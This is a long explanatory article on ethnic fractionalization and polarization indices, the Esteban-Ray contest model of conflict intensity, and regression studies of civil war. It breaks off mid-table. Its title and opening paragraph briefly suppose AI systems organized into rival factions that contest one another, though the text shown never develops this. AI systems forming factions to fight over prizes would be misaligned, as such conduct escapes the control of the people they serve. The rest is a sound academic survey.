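# Ethnic polarization and fractionalization as predictors of civil conflict, and what they suggest about AI factions

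## What the two indices measure

Ethnic fractionalization and ethnic polarization are two numbers that summarize how a country's population divides into ethnic groups. Fractionalization rises as the groups become smaller and more numerous. Polarization peaks when there are two groups of equal size, and falls when the population splits further. Economists and political scientists calculate both from a list of groups and their shares of the population, then test which of them is associated with civil war. Both could be calculated the same way for AI systems acting together in rival factions.

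*Ethnicity, Insurgency, and Civil War* (Fearon and Laitin 2003) examined 161 countries from 1945 to 1999 and found that fractionalization, the standard index of ethnic diversity, barely predicted where civil wars occurred. The economists Paul Collier and Anke Hoeffler reached much the same result at about the same time. Both findings ran against what Fearon and Laitin called an influential conventional wisdom, that ethnic and religious antagonisms lie at the root of many or most civil wars.

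In *Ethnic Polarization, Potential Conflict, and Civil Wars* (2005), Montalvo and Reynal-Querol argued that polarization predicted civil war where fractionalization did not, and that researchers who had concluded that ethnicity has little to do with civil war had used the wrong index. Esteban, Mayoral and Ray, in *Ethnicity and Conflict* (2012), wrote that researchers had taken the fractionalization index "off the shelf" because it gave the expected results for economic growth and public services, and that nobody had argued that it captured the divisions people fight over.

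The political scientist Horowitz argued in *Ethnic Groups in Conflict* (1985), as Montalvo and Reynal-Querol summarize him, that conflict is worst where a large minority faces a majority, and milder in societies that are either very homogeneous or very diverse. A society with only a few groups has fewer lines of division, but Horowitz wrote, in a passage that Esteban and colleagues quote, that these "run through the whole society and are of greater magnitude". If he was right, the risk of conflict first rises with diversity and then falls, and an index that always rises with diversity will miss this pattern.

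### Fractionalization and binary polarization

Write sᵢ for the share of the population that belongs to group i, so that all the shares add up to 1. Fractionalization, F, is the probability that two people drawn at random belong to different groups:

F = 1 − Σ sᵢ²

The term sᵢ² is the chance that both people come from group i, so the sum is the chance that they come from the same group, and F is the chance that they come from different groups.

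Marta Reynal-Querol proposed the polarization index in 2002 as a measure of how close a population comes to a split into two equal halves, the distribution that Joan Esteban and Debraj Ray had shown in a formal model to produce the most conflict. Her index treats every pair of groups as equally different, hence the name binary polarization, or RQ:

RQ = 4 Σ sᵢ²(1 − sᵢ)

The factor of 4 makes the index run from 0 to 1. Like F, RQ can be interpreted in terms of random draws. F is the chance that two people drawn at random belong to different groups. If three people are drawn, the chance that exactly two of them share a group is 3 Σ sᵢ²(1 − sᵢ), and RQ is four thirds of that chance.

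Guatemala shows how far apart the two can lie. Montalvo and Reynal-Querol give its population as 55 percent Ladino (mestizo), 42 percent Maya and 3 percent other small groups. Treating that last 3 percent as a single group, the sums are:

F = 1 − (0.3025 + 0.1764 + 0.0009) = 0.52

RQ = 4 × (0.3025 × 0.45 + 0.1764 × 0.58 + 0.0009 × 0.97) = 0.96

So Guatemala is middling on fractionalization and close to the maximum on polarization. Kenya is the reverse, with an F of 0.89 and an RQ of 0.38 in the same data, and India is similar at 0.90 and 0.35. Both are among the most fractionalized countries in the world, but their polarization is below the country average of 0.51.

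The difference comes from the extra sᵢ in the RQ formula, which weights each group's term by the group's size. Small groups make up a larger share of F than of the population, and a smaller share of RQ. Guatemala's 3 percent accounts for nearly 6 percent of the country's F but less than half a percent of its RQ.

With exactly two groups, RQ is always twice F, despite the extra weight. If one group has share s and the other 1 − s, then F = 2s(1 − s) and RQ = 4s(1 − s), so a researcher who studied only two-group countries would get the same answer from either index. Only 3.6 percent of the countries in Montalvo and Reynal-Querol's data have exactly two groups, but many others have one dominant group, and their RQ is close to twice their F.

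At high diversity, the two indices must diverge. The RQ formula expands to 4 Σ sᵢ² − 4 Σ sᵢ³, and the first sum equals 1 − F, so RQ must be less than 4(1 − F). This limit falls as F rises. A country with an F of 0.90, for example, cannot have an RQ above 0.40, whatever the sizes of its groups. For n groups of equal size, F = 1 − 1/n and RQ = 4(n − 1)/n².

| Number of equal groups | F | RQ |
|---|---|---|
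| 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.19 |

Kenya and India both score much as ten equal groups would. When Montalvo and Reynal-Querol plotted one index against the other for real countries, they found a strong positive correlation at low levels of fractionalization, none in the middle range and a negative one at the top, and the shape was much the same with three different sources of data. (Their printed country scores need a little care. Tanzania appears with an F of 0.96 and an RQ of 0.27, which is above the ceiling of 0.16, so either there is a misprint or the shares behind the scores do not add up to 1.)

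RQ captures one part of Horowitz's idea very well. His dangerous case requires a minority that is both large and undivided, so a measure of that danger should fall when the minority fragments. When a majority of 55 percent faces a single minority of 45 percent, F is 0.50 and RQ is 0.99. If the minority splits into nine groups of 5 percent each, F rises to 0.68, while RQ falls to 0.63.

RQ is no better than F at capturing the effect of majority rule. Fearon (2003), in *Ethnic Structure and Cultural Diversity around the World*, objected that F is insensitive to it. He compared a country of three equal groups with one divided 55, 30 and 15, where a single group can win every vote. One would expect quite different politics in the two countries, but F is 0.67 in the first and 0.59 in the second. RQ differs even less, at 0.89 and 0.87. Both formulas are smooth, so neither index jumps when a group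 passes 50 percent.

### Distance between groups

F and RQ also both simplify by treating every pair of groups as equally different. Fearon illustrated the problem with Belarus and Cyprus, which have nearly identical F scores of 0.37 and 0.36. Belarus was 78 percent Belarusian, with Russian, Polish and Ukrainian minorities, and Cyprus was 78 percent Greek and 18 percent Turkish. But the groups in Belarus speak related Slavic languages and share many customs, whereas Greeks and Turks differ in religion and speak languages from unrelated families.

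Two further indices take this into account. Let dᵢⱼ be the distance between groups i and j, with 0 for no difference. The Greenberg-Gini index, G, is the average distance between the groups of two people drawn at random, and distance-weighted polarization, P, has the same form with one of the shares squared:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ sᵢ sⱼ dᵢⱼ

P = Σᵢ Σⱼ sᵢ² sⱼ dᵢⱼ

If every distance between different groups is set to 1, G becomes F and P becomes a quarter of RQ. G and P use the actual distances between groups, while P and RQ give extra weight to large groups by squaring their shares. Esteban and colleagues consider this squaring conceptually very important because it makes a group's size matter beyond its head count.

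Esteban and Ray devised their polarization measure for incomes in 1994, and its exponent on a group's share could take a range of values above 1. (At exactly 1, the measure becomes the Gini coefficient, the common measure of income inequality.) Montalvo and Reynal-Querol report that when distance records only whether or not a person belongs to a group, the share must be squared for the index to behave as a measure of polarization should.

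The distances between groups are harder to measure. Ideally, they would reflect how far apart the groups are in what they want from government. No such data exist for most countries, and Esteban and colleagues point out that the data would be suspect anyway, because a history of fighting drives attitudes apart, so the measured distance would partly result from the conflict it was meant to explain. Researchers usually use the distance between the groups' languages instead. Linguists arrange languages in family trees, and two languages that share many branches before they diverge probably belong to peoples who separated relatively recently.

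Esteban and colleagues define the similarity *s* of two languages as the number of branches they share divided by 15, the greatest number in the tree. The distance between the languages is 1 − *s*^δ. Spanish and Basque come from unrelated families and share no branches, so their distance is 1. Spanish and Catalan share seven, which gives a similarity of 0.47. Their distance is 0.32 if δ is 0.5, the value Fearon used, but only 0.04 if δ is 0.05, the value Esteban and colleagues prefer. With a low δ, only the deep splits between language families matter much. A very high δ makes any difference count as complete, which reduces the index to RQ.

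When Fearon replaced F with an index of the G type, Belarus fell from 0.37 to 0.22 and Cyprus stayed at 0.36, which seems right. But Hutu and Tutsi in Burundi speak the same language, so the linguistic distance between them is zero, and a P or G score based on language alone would show no ethnic division in the country. The same is true of the Somali clans.

### Lists of groups

Each of these scores depends on a list of ethnic groups that someone had to draw up. For decades the standard source was the *Atlas Narodov Mira*, which Soviet ethnographers compiled in the early 1960s, sorting people mainly by language. Montalvo and Reynal-Querol preferred the *World Christian Encyclopedia*, which divides populations very finely, and kept only the divisions they judged most important. They judged importance by how long the groups had lived apart with little intermarriage, a test they borrowed from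 the political scientist Tatu Vanhanen.

Fearon wanted to list the ethnic groups that a country's own people would name. Ideally, he would have surveyed a random sample of the population and asked each person to list the country's main ethnic groups. He could not run that survey in 160 countries, so he approximated the answers from reference works and specialist studies, looking above all for groups in which people define membership by descent. *Ethnic and Cultural Diversity by Country* (Fearon 2003) lists the resulting 822 groups, each with at least 1 percent of its country's population in the early 1990s. QoG Data, a compilation of country statistics, still distributes Fearon's scores, with the 2003 values carried forward to 2025, so a study of recent wars that relies on them is using populations as they stood some thirty years ago.

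*Ethnologue*, a catalogue of the world's languages, is far less selective than Fearon's list. Around 2010 it included about 6,900 living languages. It listed 291 for Mexico, where Fearon had four groups: Mestizo, Amerindian, White and Mayan. Esteban and colleagues concede that it would be "ludicrous" to suppose that wars follow all these linguistic divisions. They use the catalogue as a check because nobody could have compiled it with the wars in mind.

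The choice of which ethnic groups to list can move a country from one end of the scale to the other. Jordan has the highest polarization score of any country in Montalvo and Reynal-Querol's data, 0.98. But the Soviet team counted both Palestinians and Transjordanians as Arabs because they all speak Arabic, which would put both indices close to 0. Papua New Guinea scores 0.35 on F and 0.67 on RQ in Montalvo and Reynal-Querol's data, which suggests that its population was divided into a few broad categories. Fearon, following the anthropologists, found several thousand small communities there, none with as much as 1 percent of the population, which puts F close to 1 and RQ close to 0.

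Splitting a group in two always raises F, but it can raise or lower RQ depending on which group is split. If a population consists of two equal groups and one of them is split in half, F rises from 0.50 to 0.63 and RQ falls from 1.00 to 0.88. But if it consists of a 90 percent majority and a 10 percent minority, splitting the majority in half raises RQ from 0.36 to 0.93. Disputes about whether a large people is "really" one group or two therefore matter a good deal for the polarization score.

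They also leave room for hindsight. In 1960 the Soviet ethnographers reasonably saw Somalia as a homogeneous nation with one language and one religion. After the civil war of the 1990s, Fearon observed, an analyst would be tempted to count the clans as separate groups and present Somalia as proof that diversity causes war. Botswana's large Tswana majority also divides into eight subtribes, but Botswana prospered, so people describe it as homogeneous. A researcher who picks the groups after seeing the outcome can confirm almost any theory. One defence is to use a list made before the wars, which is an advantage of the old Soviet atlas despite its oddities.

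Another is to repeat the analysis with several lists, which agree moderately well. Fearon's F scores correlate at 0.75 with those from the Soviet atlas, so the two share a little over half of their variation. For P, Esteban and colleagues found a correlation of 0.70 between scores based on Fearon's groups and those based on *Ethnologue*. This is enough agreement for a strong worldwide pattern to show up with either list, but too little to put much trust in a single country's score.

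### Incidence, onset and the death thresholds

Most of the studies take their conflict data from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), which works jointly with the Uppsala Conflict Data Program. PRIO records an armed conflict when two parties, at least one of them the government of a state, fight over government or territory and battle deaths reach a set threshold. Researchers use three such thresholds, and Montalvo and Reynal-Querol counted how often countries crossed each one between 1960 and 1999.

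| Battle deaths required | Share of five-year periods with conflict | Share of countries with conflict at any time |
|---|---|---|
| 25 in a year | 22.2% | 53.6% |
| 25 in a year and 1,000 over the whole conflict | 14.4% | 33.1% |
| 1,000 in a year | 10.1% | 29.2% |

Other datasets use different criteria. Fearon and Laitin, for instance, required at least 1,000 total deaths, an average of at least 100 a year, and at least 100 deaths on each side. They included the last condition to exclude one-sided massacres.

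Incidence means that a conflict is under way in a given period, even if it began earlier, while onset means that a new conflict begins. Long wars therefore weigh heavily in a count of incidence. In the data of Esteban and colleagues, Guatemala has thirty years of conflict between 1960 and 2008. An unbroken war of that length would count in at least six five-year periods in a study of incidence, but only once in a study of onset. A factor that only prolongs wars could therefore look like a cause of war in a study of incidence and show no effect in a study of onset.

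The recorded onset of a war depends partly on the death threshold, because an insurgency or a crackdown may have been going on for some time before the twenty-fifth death of the year. Researchers must also decide how long a lull has to last before renewed fighting counts as a new conflict. Esteban and colleagues tried two, five and eight years.

Most of the theory is about intensity, meaning how much the parties spend or destroy, and studies usually use battle deaths as a proxy for it. The thresholds are a crude way to grade intensity. Guatemala's war never reached 1,000 battle deaths in any single year of the PRIO data, so a study that uses the highest threshold leaves it out, although the total killed was considerable. The thresholds are also not adjusted for population. A large country will cross them more easily than a small one with the same level of violence per head, so these studies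 nearly always control for population.

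## Contest theory: when two groups fight harder than many

The economists Joan Esteban and Debraj Ray studied why polarization should go together with conflict. Their 1994 definition of polarization did not model fighting. By 2011 they had developed a contest model, in which groups spend resources to win a prize and each group's chance of winning is its share of the total spending. Whether two large groups fight harder than many small ones in this model depends mainly on what the winner gets.

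### From antagonism to a contest

Esteban and Ray's 1994 paper, *On the Measurement of Polarization*, describes a polarized society as one with a great deal of antagonism between people. *Revisiting the Measurement of Polarization* (2025) summarizes this antagonism as coming from people's alienation from members of other groups and their identification with their own. Esteban and Ray measured alienation by the distance between two groups and identification by the size of a person's own group, then added up the antagonism over all pairs of people.

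The distance-weighted index P adds up antagonism across all pairs of people. If a member of group i identifies with the group in proportion to its share sᵢ, that person's antagonism towards a member of group j is sᵢdᵢⱼ. Such pairs make up a fraction sᵢsⱼ of all pairs, so they add sᵢ²sⱼdᵢⱼ to P. The share sᵢ is squared because group size affects both the number of people and how strongly they identify.

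Identification might also rise faster or slower than in proportion to size. Esteban and Ray narrowed the choice with axioms, formal statements about when polarization should rise or fall. One axiom covers three groups equally spaced along a line. The middle group is as large as the other two combined, and one of the end groups is tiny. If people leave the tiny group for the other end group, polarization should not fall, because they added little to social tension before and now belong to a much larger group that is just as opposed to the middle. Together with axioms from a later paper, this one leaves the squared share as the only possibility.

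To show that polarized societies fight more, Esteban and Ray needed a model of how people behave in a conflict as well as a definition of polarization. They published one in *Conflict and Distribution* (1999) and restated it in a simple form in *Polarization, Fractionalization and Conflict* (2008). Each group wants a different policy, and the winner imposes its own. Every member of group i contributes an effort rᵢ, which may be money, time or risk, so a group of size sᵢ contributes sᵢrᵢ in total. Its chance of winning is sᵢrᵢ divided by R, the effort of all groups combined. R also measures the intensity of the conflict, since the effort produces nothing except a change in who wins.

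The cost of effort to each person rises with its square, so contributing twice as much costs four times as much. This favours large groups in a fight over policy, because they can spread the same total over more people. Each group's best effort depends on what the others spend. In equilibrium no group gains by changing its own effort, and group i's chance of winning is

pᵢ = sᵢ² / (sᵢ² + R²)

where R takes the value that makes all the chances add up to 1. With two groups, each group's chance equals its population share, and R is the square root of s(1 − s), which is highest at an even split.

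With more than two groups, R rises and falls much as polarization does. It peaks when the population is divided into two equal groups and drops when a small group splits, because a small group faces a large combined opposition and has little to gain from contributing heavily.

### Public and private prizes

In that version of the model, groups fight only over a public prize, which every member of the winning group enjoys in full, however large the group is. The winners might declare a religious state, ban a rival's party or suppress its language. Esteban and Ray's *Linking Conflict to Inequality and Polarization* (2011) added a private prize, which the winners have to divide among themselves. Esteban and colleagues give oil revenue, tax breaks and loot as examples.

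A private prize gives a winning group the same total gain whatever its size, while the total gain from a public prize grows with membership. For example, if the private prize is worth 1 per head of the whole population, a winning group with half the population gets 2 per member, and a group with a tenth of it gets 10 per member.

When the prize is control over policy, the losers have to live under the winner's policies, and they lose more the further those policies are from their own preferences, a distance written as dᵢⱼ. When the prize is oil money, it makes no difference to the losers which other group gets it.

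The 2011 model also includes cohesion, α, which is the weight a member places on the group's gains relative to their own. At α = 0 people consider only themselves, and at α = 1 they choose the effort that is best for the whole group. Esteban and Ray leave the interpretation of α open. It could be altruism, or a leader's success in getting people to contribute through monitoring, promises and threats.

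It is simplest to see how the indices enter when groups are fully cohesive and costs are quadratic, as above. Write λ for the public share of the prize and ρ for the average effort per head. A member of group i keeps contributing until the cost of a little more effort equals the gain to the group from a slightly better chance of winning, which gives

rᵢρ = Σⱼ pⱼ [λsᵢdᵢⱼ + (1 − λ)]

with the sum running over all rival groups. The group's own share sᵢ appears in the public part of the bracket but not in the private part. Now suppose that people in all groups contribute about equally, so that every rᵢ is close to ρ and every group's chance of winning is close to its population share. Averaging over the population then gives

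ρ² ≈ λP + (1 − λ)F

Polarization therefore goes with the public part of the prize and fractionalization with the private part. For any level of cohesion, with m groups and a population of N, the full result is

intensity ≈ α[λP + (1 − λ)F] + (1 − α)[λG + (1 − λ)(m − 1)]/N

Intensity here means effort per head multiplied by the marginal cost of effort. This product is ρ² when costs are quadratic. Esteban and colleagues interpret it as the value wasted in the conflict relative to the value at stake.

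The first bracket is the effort people make for their group, and the second is the effort they would make for purely selfish reasons. Selfish people still care how far the winner's policies are from their own, so distances matter. But they ignore the benefit to fellow members, so group size has no extra weight and the Greenberg-Gini index G replaces P. The m − 1 reflects the private prize, which is worth more to each member of a small group.

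### Free riding and cohesion

Dividing the selfish terms by the whole population makes them negligible in any country. Someone in a group of five million who goes to fight takes on all the danger and hardship of doing so but barely changes the group's chance of winning. A selfish person therefore does better to free ride, leaving the effort to others and sharing in the gain if they succeed.

For ten million people in two equal groups at distance 1, with half the prize public, the formula gives an intensity of 0.375 with full cohesion and 0.000000075 with none, and effort per head falls by a factor of more than 2,000. With slight cohesion, where people give their group's gains a weight of just 1 percent, effort is still a tenth of its level under full cohesion.

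In a large population, cohesion multiplies P and F by the same amount, so it changes how hard everyone fights but not whether two groups fight harder than ten. In a small population, the selfish terms also matter, as they can in laboratory contests with a handful of players.

All this rests on the strong assumption that every group is equally cohesive. Esteban and Ray think cohesion probably weakens as groups grow, and they derive a version of the formula that allows for it. In the extreme case where cohesion is inversely proportional to a group's share, the extra weight on large groups cancels out and P becomes G. Conflict among equal-sized groups at equal distances then always intensifies as the number of groups rises, whatever the prize. So the argument that two large groups are especially dangerous holds only if large groups are nearly as good as small ones at getting their members to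 contribute.

The formula also assumes that people in all groups contribute about equally, which they usually do not. Members of small groups contribute more when the prize is private, because each stands to gain more, and less when it is public. Esteban and Ray drew random populations of five groups, solved the model exactly and compared the results with the formula. The correlation was 0.99 for a fully private prize and 0.88 for a fully public one with equal distances. The formula is therefore least accurate where polarization alone is supposed to determine conflict, though 0.88 is still a close fit. It was more accurate at high levels of conflict.

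### How public the prize has to be

For groups of equal size at equal distances, everyone does contribute equally, and the formula is exact. With full cohesion and every distance set to 1, two equal groups have a P of 0.25 and an F of 0.50, while ten have a P of 0.09 and an F of 0.90. The intensity is 0.50 − 0.25λ for two groups and 0.90 − 0.81λ for ten. These intensities are equal when λ is 0.71.

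Two groups therefore fight harder than ten only if more than about 71 percent of the prize is public. Esteban and Ray do not give this figure. It is calculated from their formula, as are the values in the table.

| Public share of the prize | Two groups | Three groups | Ten groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| 80% | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
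| 100% | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.09 |

Two equal groups fight harder than m equal groups when λ, the public share of the prize, exceeds 2m/(3m − 2). This threshold is 86 percent for three groups and 80 percent for four, and it never falls below two thirds as m grows. At a public share of 80 percent, three groups fight slightly harder than either two or ten. If half or less of the prize is public, conflict becomes more intense as the number of equal groups increases.

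Smaller differences between groups raise the threshold. If every distance is 0.5, so losing to a rival hurts half as much, two groups fight harder than ten only when the public share exceeds 83 percent.

Horowitz's claim that a few large groups are the dangerous case thus holds in the model for struggles over political power, religion or language, but not for struggles over oil. This condition is quite demanding, since control of a government usually brings both policy and money. Nobody can directly observe the public share of a prize, so Esteban and colleagues used rough proxies for it when they tested the formula across 138 countries. The comparison also keeps the total prize fixed, so if two large groups tend to fight over bigger prizes than ten small ones do, the table will understate how intense conflicts between the two large groups are.

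### When the cost of war keeps the peace

The formula assumes that a conflict is already under way, so Esteban and Ray warn against using the model to explain the onset of civil war. They think it is somewhat better suited to explaining incidence, and best suited to explaining a broader range of unrest that includes strikes and riots.

Their 2008 paper models the outbreak of conflict separately. A political arrangement gives each group a share of what it wants, and a group rebels if it expects to do better by fighting. Suppose the prize is entirely public and worth 1 to each member of a group that wins it outright. If two equal groups fight, each has an even chance of winning, so each member can expect 0.5 minus 0.125 for the effort, or 0.375. Both groups therefore prefer peace under any compromise that gives each of them between 0.375 and 0.625.

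When the population splits 90 to 10, war is less destructive and fewer compromises are acceptable to both groups. The large group can expect 0.855 from fighting and the small one 0.055, so peace requires the large group's share to lie between 0.855 and 0.945. Because high polarization makes war more destructive, it leaves more room for a settlement that both sides prefer. Esteban and Ray suggest that this happened during the Cold War, when challenging the division of power would have been so destructive that neither side could do it.

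With more than two groups, the danger lies in one large group facing many small ones. Suppose that a group with half the population receives half of what it wants, in proportion to its size. Solving the equations of the 2008 model for different numbers of equal rivals in the other half gives these values:

| Rivals sharing the other half | Intensity if war breaks out (R) | Large group's chance of winning | Value of war to the large group |
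|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 54% | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0.42 | 59% | 0.47 |
| 4 | 0.39 | 62% | 0.51 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 73% | 0.64 |

Against one rival the large group keeps the peace. Once it faces four or more, war is worth more to it than the 0.50 it already has, and it attacks, although the war is milder than a war between two halves would have been. Outbreak and intensity move in opposite directions. (Esteban and Ray's own illustration has the large group choosing war against just two rivals with a quarter of the population each, but the equations in the paper give peace in that case.)

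Fractionalization alone does not cause conflict to break out. If ten equal groups each have a tenth of what they want, war is worth only 0.055 to each group, compared with 0.1 from peace, so none attacks. Esteban and Ray acknowledge this and conclude that conflict should be most common somewhere between the extremes. A study that looks for a straight-line relationship could easily miss this pattern.

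Peace between two large groups also depends on the political system. Under pure majority rule, a group with 49 percent of the population gets nothing in peacetime. Fighting is worth 0.365 to it, so it fights, and the war is about as intense as the model allows. A dictatorship has the same problem. So a highly polarized society can have a secure peace or the most intense wars, depending on whether the losing side has a share in government. Esteban and Ray concede that their version of majority rule is a caricature, because real democracies usually protect minorities to some extent.

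The deterrence argument is also limited because it treats the prize as wholly public. Esteban and Ray note that small groups can start conflicts too when private prizes are at stake. A small group that captures a diamond mine, for example, has few members to share it with.

### Coordination costs and failed bargains

Paul Collier offered a simpler explanation of why very diverse countries might be relatively safe. A rebellion needs many people to act together, which is easier when they share a language and an identity. Where the population is split into many small groups, any rebellion large enough to threaten the government has to recruit from several of them, which makes it harder to coordinate. Collier later used a measure he called dominance, classing a society as dominated if its largest group made up between 45 and 90 percent of the population.

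Coordination problems and the contest model can both produce a pattern of less conflict at high diversity in country data. If coordination is the obstacle, many small groups should make large rebellions rarer whatever the rebels want, whereas in the contest model ten groups fight harder than two when the prize is oil. The explanations also differ on who starts the fighting. Collier argues that fragmentation hinders rebels, while in the 2008 model it gives the large group a reason to attack, because its opponents have become weak.

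The contest model leaves out alliances, such as small groups joining together against a large one. If groups could ally easily, ten of them might form two coalitions, and the indices would have to describe the coalitions instead of the original groups. The difficulty of coordinating is one reason that might not happen. Collier's argument therefore partly explains which groups become contestants, which Esteban and Ray take as given.

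James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) raises a deeper difficulty. The paper is about states, but its argument applies equally well to groups within a state. War destroys resources, so there should always be some settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. To explain a war, one has to explain why the two sides failed to reach such a settlement.

This objection applies to the 2008 model. When the large group faces ten small ones, it expects 0.64 from war and each small group expects about 0.01. If the large group received 0.65 and each small group 0.035, everyone would be better off than in a war. War breaks out in the model only because the sharing rule is fixed. Esteban and Ray are aware of the problem and cite Fearon and others on why societies fail to adapt their institutions, but they take the political system as given.

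Fearon considered several ways bargaining can fail. Each side may have private information about its own strength and a reason to exaggerate it, so each misjudges what the other would accept. Or the sides may agree on a fair division but have no way to guarantee that it will last. A minority that lays down its weapons, for example, has to trust the majority not to take back its concessions. Neither F nor P measures any of these problems. Two equal groups with a great deal to lose may still go to war if both expect to win, and they then suffer the heavy losses that were supposed to deter them.

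A third possibility is that the stakes, such as a state religion or the status of a holy city, are harder to divide than money. These are public prizes, the kind two large groups fight over hardest, so this explanation may be linked to polarization. Esteban and Ray's 2008 model leaves the problem out by letting groups settle on a blend of the policies they want. Fearon doubted that truly indivisible stakes explain many wars, since one side can usually compensate the other with something else.

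## Country statistics: the 2005 finding for polarization

### Little effect of fractionalization

Fearon and Laitin found that fractionalization barely predicts civil war. They used a list of 127 wars but set aside the 13 anticolonial ones for most of their analysis. For each country and year, they recorded whether a new war had started, which happened in about 2% of country-years.

They then ran a logit regression, which estimates how the odds of an event change with several conditions at once. (The odds are the chance that the event happens divided by the chance that it does not.) Each condition gets a coefficient b, and a one-unit rise in that condition multiplies the odds by e^b. The coefficient for fractionalization was 0.17, with a standard error of 0.37. Taken at face value, the yearly odds of a new war would be 18 percent higher in a country where no two people share a group than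 in a perfectly homogeneous one. But the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 43 percent lower to 145 percent higher, so the result does not rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

Diverse countries had more civil wars than homogeneous ones, but this strong relationship disappeared when Fearon and Laitin controlled for income. Countries with $1,000 less income per head had 41 percent higher odds of a war starting. A country at the tenth percentile of income had an 18 percent chance of a war starting within a decade, compared with 1 percent for a country at the ninetieth percentile. Fractionalization did not predict war any better when they counted only wars they classed as at least partly ethnic.

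Controlling for income could hide part of diversity's effect. If ethnic divisions make a country poor or weaken its government, they may cause wars indirectly. Fearon and Laitin accept this possibility, but argue that the violence would then come from poverty and weak government more than from ethnic antagonism.

Fearon and Laitin's own explanation is that most of these wars were insurgencies, which small, lightly armed bands fight from rural bases. If 500 to 2,000 guerrillas can keep a destructive war going for years, the average level of grievance in an ethnic group may not matter much. The guerrillas' ability to hide from the government matters more, and a poor state with badly paid police and few rural roads will struggle to find them. Wars were also more common in mountainous countries and in populous ones, and the odds of war were about five times higher in a country's first two years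 of independence. Fearon and Laitin don't deny that ethnic grievances motivate many rebels, but they think such grievances are too common to explain why war breaks out in one country and not another.

They also tested Horowitz's claim about large minorities by marking the countries that had an ethnic majority and a minority of at least 8 percent. Other things being equal, these countries had slightly fewer wars than the others, but the difference was not significant. But this was a crude test of polarization, because it treats a country divided 90 to 10 the same as one divided 51 to 49, although RQ is 0.36 in the first and almost 1 in the second.

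### Ethnic dominance

Collier and Hoeffler (2004), in *Greed and grievance in civil war*, divided the years from 1960 to 1999 into five-year episodes and tried to predict which of them a war would start in. They listed 79 wars, but missing economic data left only 46 in their main regression. Fearon and Laitin had criticized an earlier version of the study for this, because economic data tend to be missing for poor countries at war.

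Collier and Hoeffler compared two explanations of rebellion. The grievance model included ethnic and religious divisions, inequality and political repression. The opportunity model included factors that affect whether rebels can find money, recruits and places to hide. They measured each model's fit by its pseudo-R², which is 0 for a model that does no better than giving every country the same chance of war, and 1 for a model that gets every case right. The grievance model had a pseudo-R² of 0.13 and the opportunity model 0.24. Adding the grievance variables to the opportunity model did not improve it significantly.

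They explain the effect of poverty differently from Fearon and Laitin, arguing that people with little income to lose are cheap to recruit. They give the example of the Russian civil war, when peasant soldiers deserted ten times as often in summer as in winter because they had a harvest to bring in. The same statistics fit both explanations, as well as a third, that poor people rebel because they are poor.

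One ethnic variable, dominance, remained in Collier and Hoeffler's final model. It is Collier's measure of whether the largest group makes up 45 to 90 percent of the population. The reasoning was that where people vote along ethnic lines, a majority can permanently shut a minority out of power, and the larger the minority, the more the majority can take from it. Collier and Hoeffler report that dominance nearly doubles the risk of war. By their coefficients, an otherwise average country has about a 9 percent chance of a war starting within five years without dominance and 16 percent with it.

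Diversity beyond that point lowered the risk of civil conflict. A society with the highest possible score on their combined index of ethnic and religious fractionalization had a quarter of the risk of a homogeneous one. They attributed this to the difficulty of holding a mixed rebel army together. So as a country becomes more diverse, its risk first rises, when it enters the range of dominance, and then falls.

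The evidence for dominance is fairly weak. It was significant only at the 10 percent level, and not even at that level when Collier and Hoeffler used income per head in place of school enrolment. The boundaries are also suspect. Montalvo and Reynal-Querol point out that Collier chose 45 and 90 percent because the effect was largest and most significant there. Trying many cut-offs and keeping the best one tends to exaggerate the effect. The raw data showed almost no difference, with a dominant group present in 45 percent of the episodes in which a war started and 47 percent of the peaceful ones.

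Collier and Hoeffler tried polarization too, using both Esteban and Ray's measure and RQ. Neither had a significant effect.

### The regressions of 2005

Montalvo and Reynal-Querol reached the opposite conclusion from very similar data. They also divided 1960 to 1999 into five-year periods, but they tried to explain whether a civil war was under way in each period rather than whether one had started. Critics later disputed this choice. They used PRIO's middle threshold for battle deaths. The sample covered 138 countries, with 846 complete observations.

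They took their controls from the earlier studies: income per head, population, primary commodity exports, mountainous terrain, territory separated from the mainland, and democracy. They measured income at the start of each period to reduce the chance of mistaking the damage done by a war for its cause. This works better for new wars than for those carried over from the previous period, which may already have made the country poorer.

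The table gives their coefficients, with the z-statistic (the coefficient divided by its standard error) in brackets. Researchers usually call a result significant when its z-statistic exceeds about 1.96.

| Indices included | Coefficient of F | Coefficient of RQ |
|---|---|---|
| F only | 1.19 (1.89) | |
| RQ only | | 2.37 (2.97) |
| Both | 0.17 (0.19) | 2.28 (2.23) |

On its own, fractionalization just misses significance, so it would be wrong to say that it had no relationship with war in these data. The regression with both indices is more informative. Among countries with the same fractionalization, the more polarized ones were more likely to be at war, but there was no detectable increase in war with fractionalization once polarization was held constant.

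An increase of one standard deviation in RQ (0.24) raises the probability of war by 67 percent, which would take a country from a 6 percent chance to 10 percent. Going from the average RQ of 0.51 to Guinea's 0.84 almost doubles the probability.

Montalvo and Reynal-Querol also report, in a 2002 version of their paper, that nine of the ten most ethnically polarized countries had a civil war between 1960 and 1995, compared with four of the ten most fractionalized.

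That count does not match the country scores they published in 2005. By those scores, the ten most polarized countries are Jordan, Kuwait, Saint Lucia, Guatemala, Grenada, Fiji, Morocco, Belgium, Guinea, and Trinidad and Tobago. Only Jordan, Guatemala and Morocco are on Collier and Hoeffler's list of wars. Five of the ten most fractionalized countries are on it: Uganda, India, Liberia, Nigeria and the Philippines. The 2002 version presumably used different scores or a different set of countries.

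The nine-to-four comparison is easy to remember, but it is weak evidence because a simple count ignores population. Saint Lucia and Grenada have around 100,000 people each and could hardly have a war with 1,000 battle deaths, whereas India and Nigeria are among the most populous countries. The regressions control for population, so they can show an effect of polarization that the count does not.

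### How well the result held up

Montalvo and Reynal-Querol first compared RQ with other measures of ethnic division. Dominance had no significant effect in their data, either alone or alongside RQ, while RQ remained significant (z = 2.79). The dominance measure is the same whether a group with half the population faces one rival or fifty. The size of the largest minority did not work as a substitute for RQ either, since it was not significant on its own (z = 1.32).

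They then changed the definition of civil war, keeping both indices in the regression.

| Source and definition of war | Coefficient of RQ | z |
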